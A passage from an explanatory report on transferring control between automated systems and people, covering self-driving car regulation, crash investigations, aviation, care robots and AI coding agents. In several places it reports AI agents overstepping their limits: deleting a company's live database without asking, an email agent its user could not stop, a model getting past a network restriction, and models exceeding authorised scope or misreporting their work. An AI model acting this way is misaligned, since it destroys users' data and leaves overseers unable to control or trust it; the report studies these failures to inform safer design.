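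Both accounts come mainly from the users, and neither incident was independently investigated, as an air crash would be. The failures differed in that Yue knew what was happening but could not stop it, while nobody at PocketOS had a chance to object. Even a working alarm may not be enough. When an OpenAI model got past a network restriction during training in September 2026, monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI did not stop the run until about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

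### Persistence and permission

OpenAI shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it did not reliably stay within the authority users had given it. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests it also misreported what it had done, which undermines review because a person who cannot read all of an agent's work depends on the agent's summary.

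The model had become better at finishing difficult tasks without giving up. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Jain found it hard to balance this persistence against staying within permitted limits. When a persistent agent is blocked, it looks for another way to proceed, as the agent at PocketOS did, and the user may or may not want that.

Newer models are not necessarily better at staying within their limits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test in which the company gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in none, but the next version, 6.1, fell short of that result. According to Mint, the UK's AI Security Institute also found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation.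 A model can therefore respect its limits in one test and exceed them in another. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026.

### Where the comparison with vehicles breaks down

An agent that is waiting for an answer usually does no harm, whereas a car at 100 km/h keeps moving while its driver decides what to do. A programmer can go to lunch and answer the agent's prompt an hour later. The main drawback is idle time, which helps explain why so many users switch the prompts off. A pause can do harm, though, if the agent stops halfway through moving a company's records from one system to another.

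People can also undo much of what an agent does. Programmers keep earlier versions of their code, so they can remove a bad change after merging it. An agent can also leave a log of its actions, while a driver looking up from a book has no such record. But a long log takes time to read, and the agent's summary of it may be wrong.

Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands tested a single yes-or-no decision, which is much easier than resuming a half-finished job. To measure how well people resume such jobs, researchers could stop agents at random points and give people the unfinished work, along with a full log, a short summary or neither. They could compare how long people took to continue and how many faults they left in the work. Some participants should take over from a human colleague instead, to show how much of the difficulty comes from the agent and how much from inheriting anyone's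 unfinished work.

Some actions an AI agent takes, such as emailing a customer, cannot be undone. Anthropic's February study put these at 0.8% of nearly a million sampled actions. Even at that rate, a job of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one if they were spread at random. In practice they probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so most jobs would have none and a few would have many.

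Claude made that estimate too, by judging each action from its immediate context. But whether people can reverse an action often depends on things outside that context. Deleting the PocketOS database would have been a nuisance if the company had kept recent backups somewhere else. When nobody can reverse an action, an agent's supervisor has as little time as a driver. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, slightly less than the ten seconds allowed in the motorway example, and the agent made no request first.

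## Design rules meant to make transfers safe

A supervisor with nine seconds, or a driver with ten, needs help that is already in place when control transfers. Designers and regulators have proposed several kinds of help. Some take the person out of the emergency. Others guarantee the person some time, check that they are ready, limit what the machine may do without them, or settle in advance who does what when something fails. All of these rest on assumptions about people, some better supported by evidence than others.

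### Removing the human fallback

The most direct remedy is never to ask the person in the car to take over. Supporters of skipping Level 3 argue that Level 3 lets drivers stop paying attention to the road but then requires them to take over within seconds. They add that a driver may be asleep or ill, so a Level 3 car must be able to reach safety alone anyway. A company that has built such a car has already done much of the work for Level 4.

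Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, gave up on systems that hand control back to the driver after lending employees cars that drove themselves on motorways. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters in 2017 that cameras had shown some of them napping, putting on make-up or using their phones at up to 56 mph. The trial was small, and Waymo has a commercial interest in the alternative, cars that don't hand control back. The employees were supposed to be watching the road, so the trial is better evidence against Level 2 automation than against Level 3.

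A car without a human fallback may still need human advice. Waymo's published figures amount to one remote agent for about 43 cars, and during the San Francisco blackout the queue for those agents left cars stopped in junctions. Relying on an agent is less demanding than relying on a driver, because the agent only answers a question and does not have to take control of a moving vehicle. The agent has as long to answer as the car can wait without harming anyone. That may be hours at a kerb, perhaps a minute in a junction, and no time in front of a fire engine. The remedy therefore depends on the car's ability to find somewhere harmless to stop.

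### A time budget with a machine fallback

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) keeps the human fallback and sets rules for it. It covers "automated lane keeping systems", which are SAE Level 3, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. It has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations. The original text limited the systems to 60 km/h, and an amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h.

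The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". The car must make one before a planned event, such as its motorway exit, early enough that it can still stop before the event if the driver never responds. It must also make one for likely events that it cannot know about in advance, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a lorry. The car keeps driving while it waits for the driver to respond. It switches off any built-in screen that the driver was using for something else, and it controls the wipers, lights and demister that the driver will need. The driver can override the system at any time.

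If the driver does not respond, the car performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which normally means slowing to a stop. It must wait at least ten seconds after the start of the request before beginning, unless there is a severe fault in the car or the system. In that case it may begin at once, so the driver may have no time to respond.

A separate rule requires the car to brake or swerve by itself when a collision is imminent. The regulation defines a collision as imminent if braking at less than 5 metres per second squared cannot avoid it. At 130 km/h, a stationary obstacle meets this definition once it is about 130 metres, or 3.6 seconds, away. The rule follows Bainbridge's advice that a machine must handle alone anything that develops too fast for a person.

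The higher speed limit makes the task harder. Suppose the driver never responds, and the car holds its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the most the regulation normally allows in this manoeuvre. The car needs 201 metres to stop from 60 km/h and 524 metres from 130 km/h. Few car sensors can reliably recognise an obstacle half a kilometre away, so the car will often have to slow down during the ten seconds, which the regulation permits.

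Ten seconds is longer than most simulator studies have allowed, but some drivers in unhurried takeovers needed more than twice as long. For them, the machine fallback matters more than the exact time limit, because braking from 130 km/h to a standstill at that rate takes another nine seconds, during which the driver can still take control. In the invented distribution used earlier for the time condition, 15% of takeovers last longer than ten seconds, but only about 1% last longer than nineteen.

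The fallback can endanger other people on the road. The regulation allows the car to stop in its own lane, as well as on the hard shoulder or in the slowest lane. Both Ford drivers hit a car standing in a live lane at night. Switching off the built-in screen also only partly addresses distraction, because a driver can keep holding a phone or a book, and handheld devices are among the things that slow takeovers.

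### New rules for driverless vehicles

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-regulation forum approved global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, the first of their kind according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The same agenda included possible amendments to more than 90 existing regulations, including Regulation 157, according to the Council of the EU.

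According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the new rules require manufacturers to run a safety management system and present a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. The rules do not rely on a single number of seconds. A parallel set of rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires simulated, track and road tests, and monitoring once vehicles are in service. AUTOCRYPT, a company that sells vehicle security, reports in *The UN GTR for ADS* that these rules cover vehicles with no human fallback.

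The regulation is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026) gives governments six months from 30 July 2026 to object, so the regulation cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. The draft fails if more than one-fifth of the governments object.

A safety case suits driverless cars because no fixed delay could cover all the ways a car might reach safety. But the value of a safety case depends on who checks its assumptions. Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX was also a reasoned argument, and it wrongly assumed pilots would recognise a fault quickly. Monitoring cars after sale could expose a similar mistake before many people die, if regulators see the data. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, calls the rules a beginning rather than a "definitive validation of this technology".

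### Checking that the driver is ready

Regulation 157 also requires the car to check that the driver is still available, from signs such as eye movements or use of the controls. Level 2 systems need a stricter check, because their drivers are supposed to watch the road the whole time. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers these systems and has been in force since September 2024. The EU has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new vehicles since July 2026.

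The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) compares Ford's monitoring system with the standard for a top rating from Euro NCAP, Europe's car-safety rating programme.

| | Ford's system in the 2024 crashes | Euro NCAP's standard |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away from the road | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | No running total | Detected at 10 seconds in total within any 30 |
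| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds was enough in San Antonio | 2 seconds |
| Phone held at the top of the steering wheel | Not detected | Detected |

The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, so he would have exceeded Euro NCAP's limit. But he had already received two alerts in that half-minute and returned to the screen after both, so a third might have had no more effect. An alert can prompt a driver to look up, but the driver must still keep looking and understand what is there. Monitoring can also miss other reasons a driver is unfit to take over. Ford designed its camera system to detect distraction, not drowsiness or alcohol, and the Philadelphia driver had been drinking. The NTSB repeated an earlier recommendation that all new cars be able to detect a driver impaired by alcohol and prevent or limit driving.

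Systems that only measure force on the steering wheel are even weaker. Before a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, a Tesla's Autopilot was on for 37 minutes and detected the driver's hands for only 25 seconds. In a later study of everyday driving, drivers using Level 2 systems that required hands on the wheel got a warning for letting go every 3.2 miles on average. At 65 mph, that is about one warning every three minutes, often enough to become routine.

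For these reasons, the NTSB treats monitoring as only one approach and prefers systems designed to keep drivers involved. It cites Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) on shared steering, which lets the driver nudge the wheel without switching the system off. The car holds its lane less precisely, and drivers stay more engaged because they can feel that the steering is imperfect. Conversely, Reagan and colleagues (2025) found that drivers did more things unrelated to driving when a newer system from the same manufacturer steered for longer without interruption. This fits the "automation conundrum" and means that an improvement customers like may make drivers worse at supervising the system. Shared steering cannot help in the hands-free mode that carmakers are now selling, though.

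The board also asked the US transport department for guidelines that would include maximum speeds for such systems. Ford's hands-on mode operates at up to 113 mph, far above the speeds at which its automatic braking can be expected to work. A lower speed gives both driver and car more time to respond. At 45 mph, the limit in the Philadelphia work zone, a car takes 60% longer to reach an obstacle than at 72 mph. Capping the speed has the advantage of assuming very little about the driver, but drivers used to choosing their own speed may dislike it.

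### Limiting what the machine may do alone

*Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* starts from the machine's authority, whereas the remedies so far have concerned the person's readiness. Gillespie adapts 4D/RCS, a design first devised for military command structures. Each part of the system, called a node, has one superior and may be a person, a machine or a mixture of the two. A human team leader is at the top. Below the leader are the interface, a manager that shares out tasks, the managers of individual tasks, and the equipment and people that do the work.

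Every node goes through the same steps:

1. It receives a task from its superior, with criteria for success, and checks that the task lies within its authorised power.
2. It draws up possible plans and uses a model of the world to predict the results of each.
3. A "value judgement" function ranks the plans against the criteria.
4. A "behaviour generator" compares the best plan with the node's authorised power. If the plan is within it, the node acts, usually by giving tasks to the nodes below.
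5. If not, the node tries the next plan. If none is acceptable, it does something safe and tells its superior, which reconsiders its own options. An unsolved problem may climb all the way to the team leader.

Gillespie keeps machine learning out of the behaviour generator because that is where decisions become actions. A learning program elsewhere in the node may suggest a plan, but the plan competes with the others and must pass the same check. Gillespie allows developers to use AI to build tools for the check, as long as the tools cannot change after installation. Such a tool gives the same output for the same input, but if it is a neural network, engineers may not know how it will respond to an input they never tested.

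If the check depends on predicted consequences, it can also fail because the prediction is wrong. Uber's software did not predict that Elaine Herzberg would cross the car's path, so a check on predicted results would have let the car continue. A limit on actions is more robust. At PocketOS, a rule that the agent could never delete a live database would have worked whatever the agent believed about the database. But designers can write such rules only for actions they have thought of, and Gillespie accepts that limits become harder to define at higher levels, where the question is whether an action is "reasonable".

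The checker that Anthropic uses for its coding agent is a language model, whereas Gillespie wants fixed limits in that role. It can judge requests that no simple rule would cover, but it can also misjudge them.

The care robot shows how the design would work in a home. The elderly person is the team leader. The robot is authorised to offer an approved medicine but never to force the person to take it, which would be assault. The interface node can repeat a refused offer after five minutes, but after several refusals it has no acceptable plan left and alerts a medical professional.

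This sequence is sensible, but someone still has to decide how many refusals count as "several". Suppose a patient has two doses a day and turns down each offer 20% of the time for harmless reasons, such as being on the phone. The table shows how many needless alerts would reach a nurse with 200 such patients if refusals were independent of each other. All the figures are invented.

| Alert after | Needless alerts per patient per year | Needless alerts for the nurse per day |
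|---|---|---|
| 2 refusals | 29 | 16 |
| 3 refusals | 6 | 3 |
| 4 refusals | 1 | 0.6 |

A sleeping patient will miss every offer, so the real numbers would be higher. If only two refusals a year among all 200 patients signalled a medical emergency, the nurse would get nearly 600 false alarms for each real one, even with a limit of three. Waiting for a fourth refusal removes most of the false alarms and adds only five minutes. That delay is acceptable for most medicines but too long for a car.

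The example also exposes a problem with the team leader's role. Gillespie gives the final say to the person who has the authority, but a patient who refuses medicine because of confusion may be the person least able to judge that refusal, so the robot has to bypass its own leader. In other teams the leader may be competent but busy. Gillespie says the interface should monitor for signs of overload and suggest ways to relieve it, but concedes that it will be hard to estimate how long a person needs to decide. The design determines who should receive a question, but somebody still has to ensure that this person can answer in time. For instance, if a car at roadworks may not pull over without permission, it has no safe action to take while it waits.

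Gillespie has not built the robot, and the paper reports no trial of the design. The strongest argument for it is legal. Each action has an authorising node, so an inquiry could find out who set the limit that allowed it.

### Settling roles before a failure

Even in a well-designed hierarchy, people can be unsure what to do in the first seconds after something breaks. In *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) argue that designers should specify in advance who stabilises the system, who diagnoses the fault and who decides what to do next. The researchers, from NASA's Ames Research Center and the University of Manchester, sorted 361 requirements from standards, reports and research papers into 21 groups. In the pattern they found, the robot normally detects a failure and makes itself safe, the human chooses the response, and they carry it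 out together. For this to work, the robot has to report the type and severity of the failure.

At the roadworks, the car might stabilise the situation by keeping its lane and slowing down, and supply the diagnosis by announcing that the lane is closed ahead. The driver would decide whether to take the wheel or let the car stop.

On Air France 447, the autopilot switched off and left the crew to stabilise the aircraft, diagnose the problem and decide what to do next, all at once. Stabilising the aircraft should have been the simplest of these jobs, but a pilot began making corrections before anyone had a diagnosis. It is an engineering question whether the automation could have held the aircraft steady without reliable airspeed. Aboard the John S. McCain, by contrast, the captain decided what to do next before anybody had established which console controlled the steering.

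Mavridou and colleagues also tested their categories on 448 requirements from 19 further sources. Only one concerned recovery from failure, three concerned starting or restarting a system, and four concerned overriding it or shutting it down. None required a decision aid to alert its user when it could not handle a problem. The researchers see a gap in how people specify teams at the limits of normal operation.

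The gap may be smaller than it appears from those numbers. The same four groups made up 8% of the first collection but less than 2% of the second, which included many papers from a single research conference. Formal standards may cover failures better than researchers do. One thorough rule can also be more useful than ten vague ones, and a few requirements in other groups, such as those on safe modes, deal with failure too.

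Some existing requirements are better than current practice. Under a US aviation standard, early warnings of a failing system should be based on how long the user will need to adjust to the change in workload. This is in effect the adaptive time budget that Liang and colleagues recently proposed for cars. Under another rule in the taxonomy, transfer procedures should specify the state of the system before and after the transfer. The drone at Nogales had such a procedure, but its pilot skipped it.

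Most requirements assume that control flows from the human to the robot, but the five experts who reviewed the taxonomy described moments when a robot may have to guide or briefly overrule a person who is mistaken or out of time. The F-16's ground-avoidance system already does this, and a rule giving the human every final decision would prohibit it.

### What the law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely with a "stop" button or similar control. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but *The National Law Review* reported in July that the EU had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028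 for others. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars or aircraft, which have their own approval laws.

The article is right to require a working stop control, as Summer Yue's runaway email agent showed. Its other provisions require more of people. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment were free to overrule their AI, and often did so when it was right. The article includes a warning about relying on a machine too much but none about relying on it too little, so developers could provide everything it lists and still produce a team that does worse than the machine alone.

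Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with the moment of transfer more directly. It creates a "user-in-charge", a person who is in a position to drive but is not driving while an approved self-driving feature is on. That person is generally immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives, and the company behind the feature is responsible instead. When the car signals the user to take over, it must give them enough time to prepare, keep driving safely during that period, and respond safely if they do nothing. The user's immunity generally ends when the period ends.

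This rule lets an inquiry establish who was responsible at any instant, as Gillespie wanted. But the law transfers responsibility all at once, and because people regain their understanding of traffic gradually, a driver who took the wheel at the last second of the period may still be working out where the other cars are when liability returns. The rule's fairness depends on how long a period regulators approve and whether they set it for the typical driver or a slow one.

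Aviation regulators have been more cautious about removing people. Manufacturers and airlines have proposed leaving one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rests. In 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published research concluding that, with today's cockpits, this could not be shown to be as safe as having two pilots on duty. The concerns included a lone pilot who falls asleep or becomes ill, the loss of cross-checking, and a colleague who is groggy after waking. A resting colleague may also be able to help very little. The captain of Air France 447 left two other pilots in the cockpit when he went to rest, and he returned only after the aircraft had stalled.

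Neogi and colleagues similarly argue that in electric aircraft designed for a single pilot, better automation may give that pilot advantages that earlier solo pilots lacked, but it does not replace a second person who can question a decision. They also cite a US rule that equipment on large airliners must behave in a "predictable and unambiguous" way and let the crew intervene as the task demands. This is close to the predictability and directability of coactive design. The rule was in force when regulators approved the 737 MAX, so a good principle also needs realistic tests of whether crews can do what is expected of them.

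### Comparing the remedies

Hazard analysis identified eight ways a transfer can fail, and the table sets the five remedies against them. The judgements in the table are a synthesis, because no experiment has compared the remedies with each other.

| Remedy | Failures it addresses | Failures it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the human fallback | Nobody in control; requests that reach a driver too late | Too many requests at once, now at a remote centre; inability to take authority back, if emergency crews cannot move a stopped car |
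| Fixed time budget and machine fallback | Nobody in control; late requests, if the car can foresee the event; inability to take authority back | Request never made; settings that differ across the transfer |
| Monitor the driver | Nobody in control because the driver has stopped watching | Late requests; mistaken beliefs about who has control; too many alerts |
| Limit the machine's authority | Both in control, because each node has one superior; some requests that a machine would otherwise never make | Late requests; too many requests for the team leader |
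| Specify roles during failure | Nobody or both in control; mistaken beliefs; settings that differ | Late requests; request never made |

Designers can combine several remedies for the case where nobody is in control. For example, a Level 3 car can monitor its driver, allow ten seconds for a takeover, and stop by itself if the driver doesn't respond. But combining remedies can create new problems, since a car that adds distraction alerts to takeover requests gives its driver more signals to tell apart.

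Cases in which the machine never requests a transfer are much harder to deal with. A time budget begins with a request, and a machine that misjudges its situation will neither send one nor escalate the problem. An attentive driver may still notice the danger, which is the best argument for monitoring, but the two Ford crashes show how easily that protection fails. Better detection addresses the problem more directly. According to the NTSB, a recent US standard for automatic emergency braking covers situations like those crashes.
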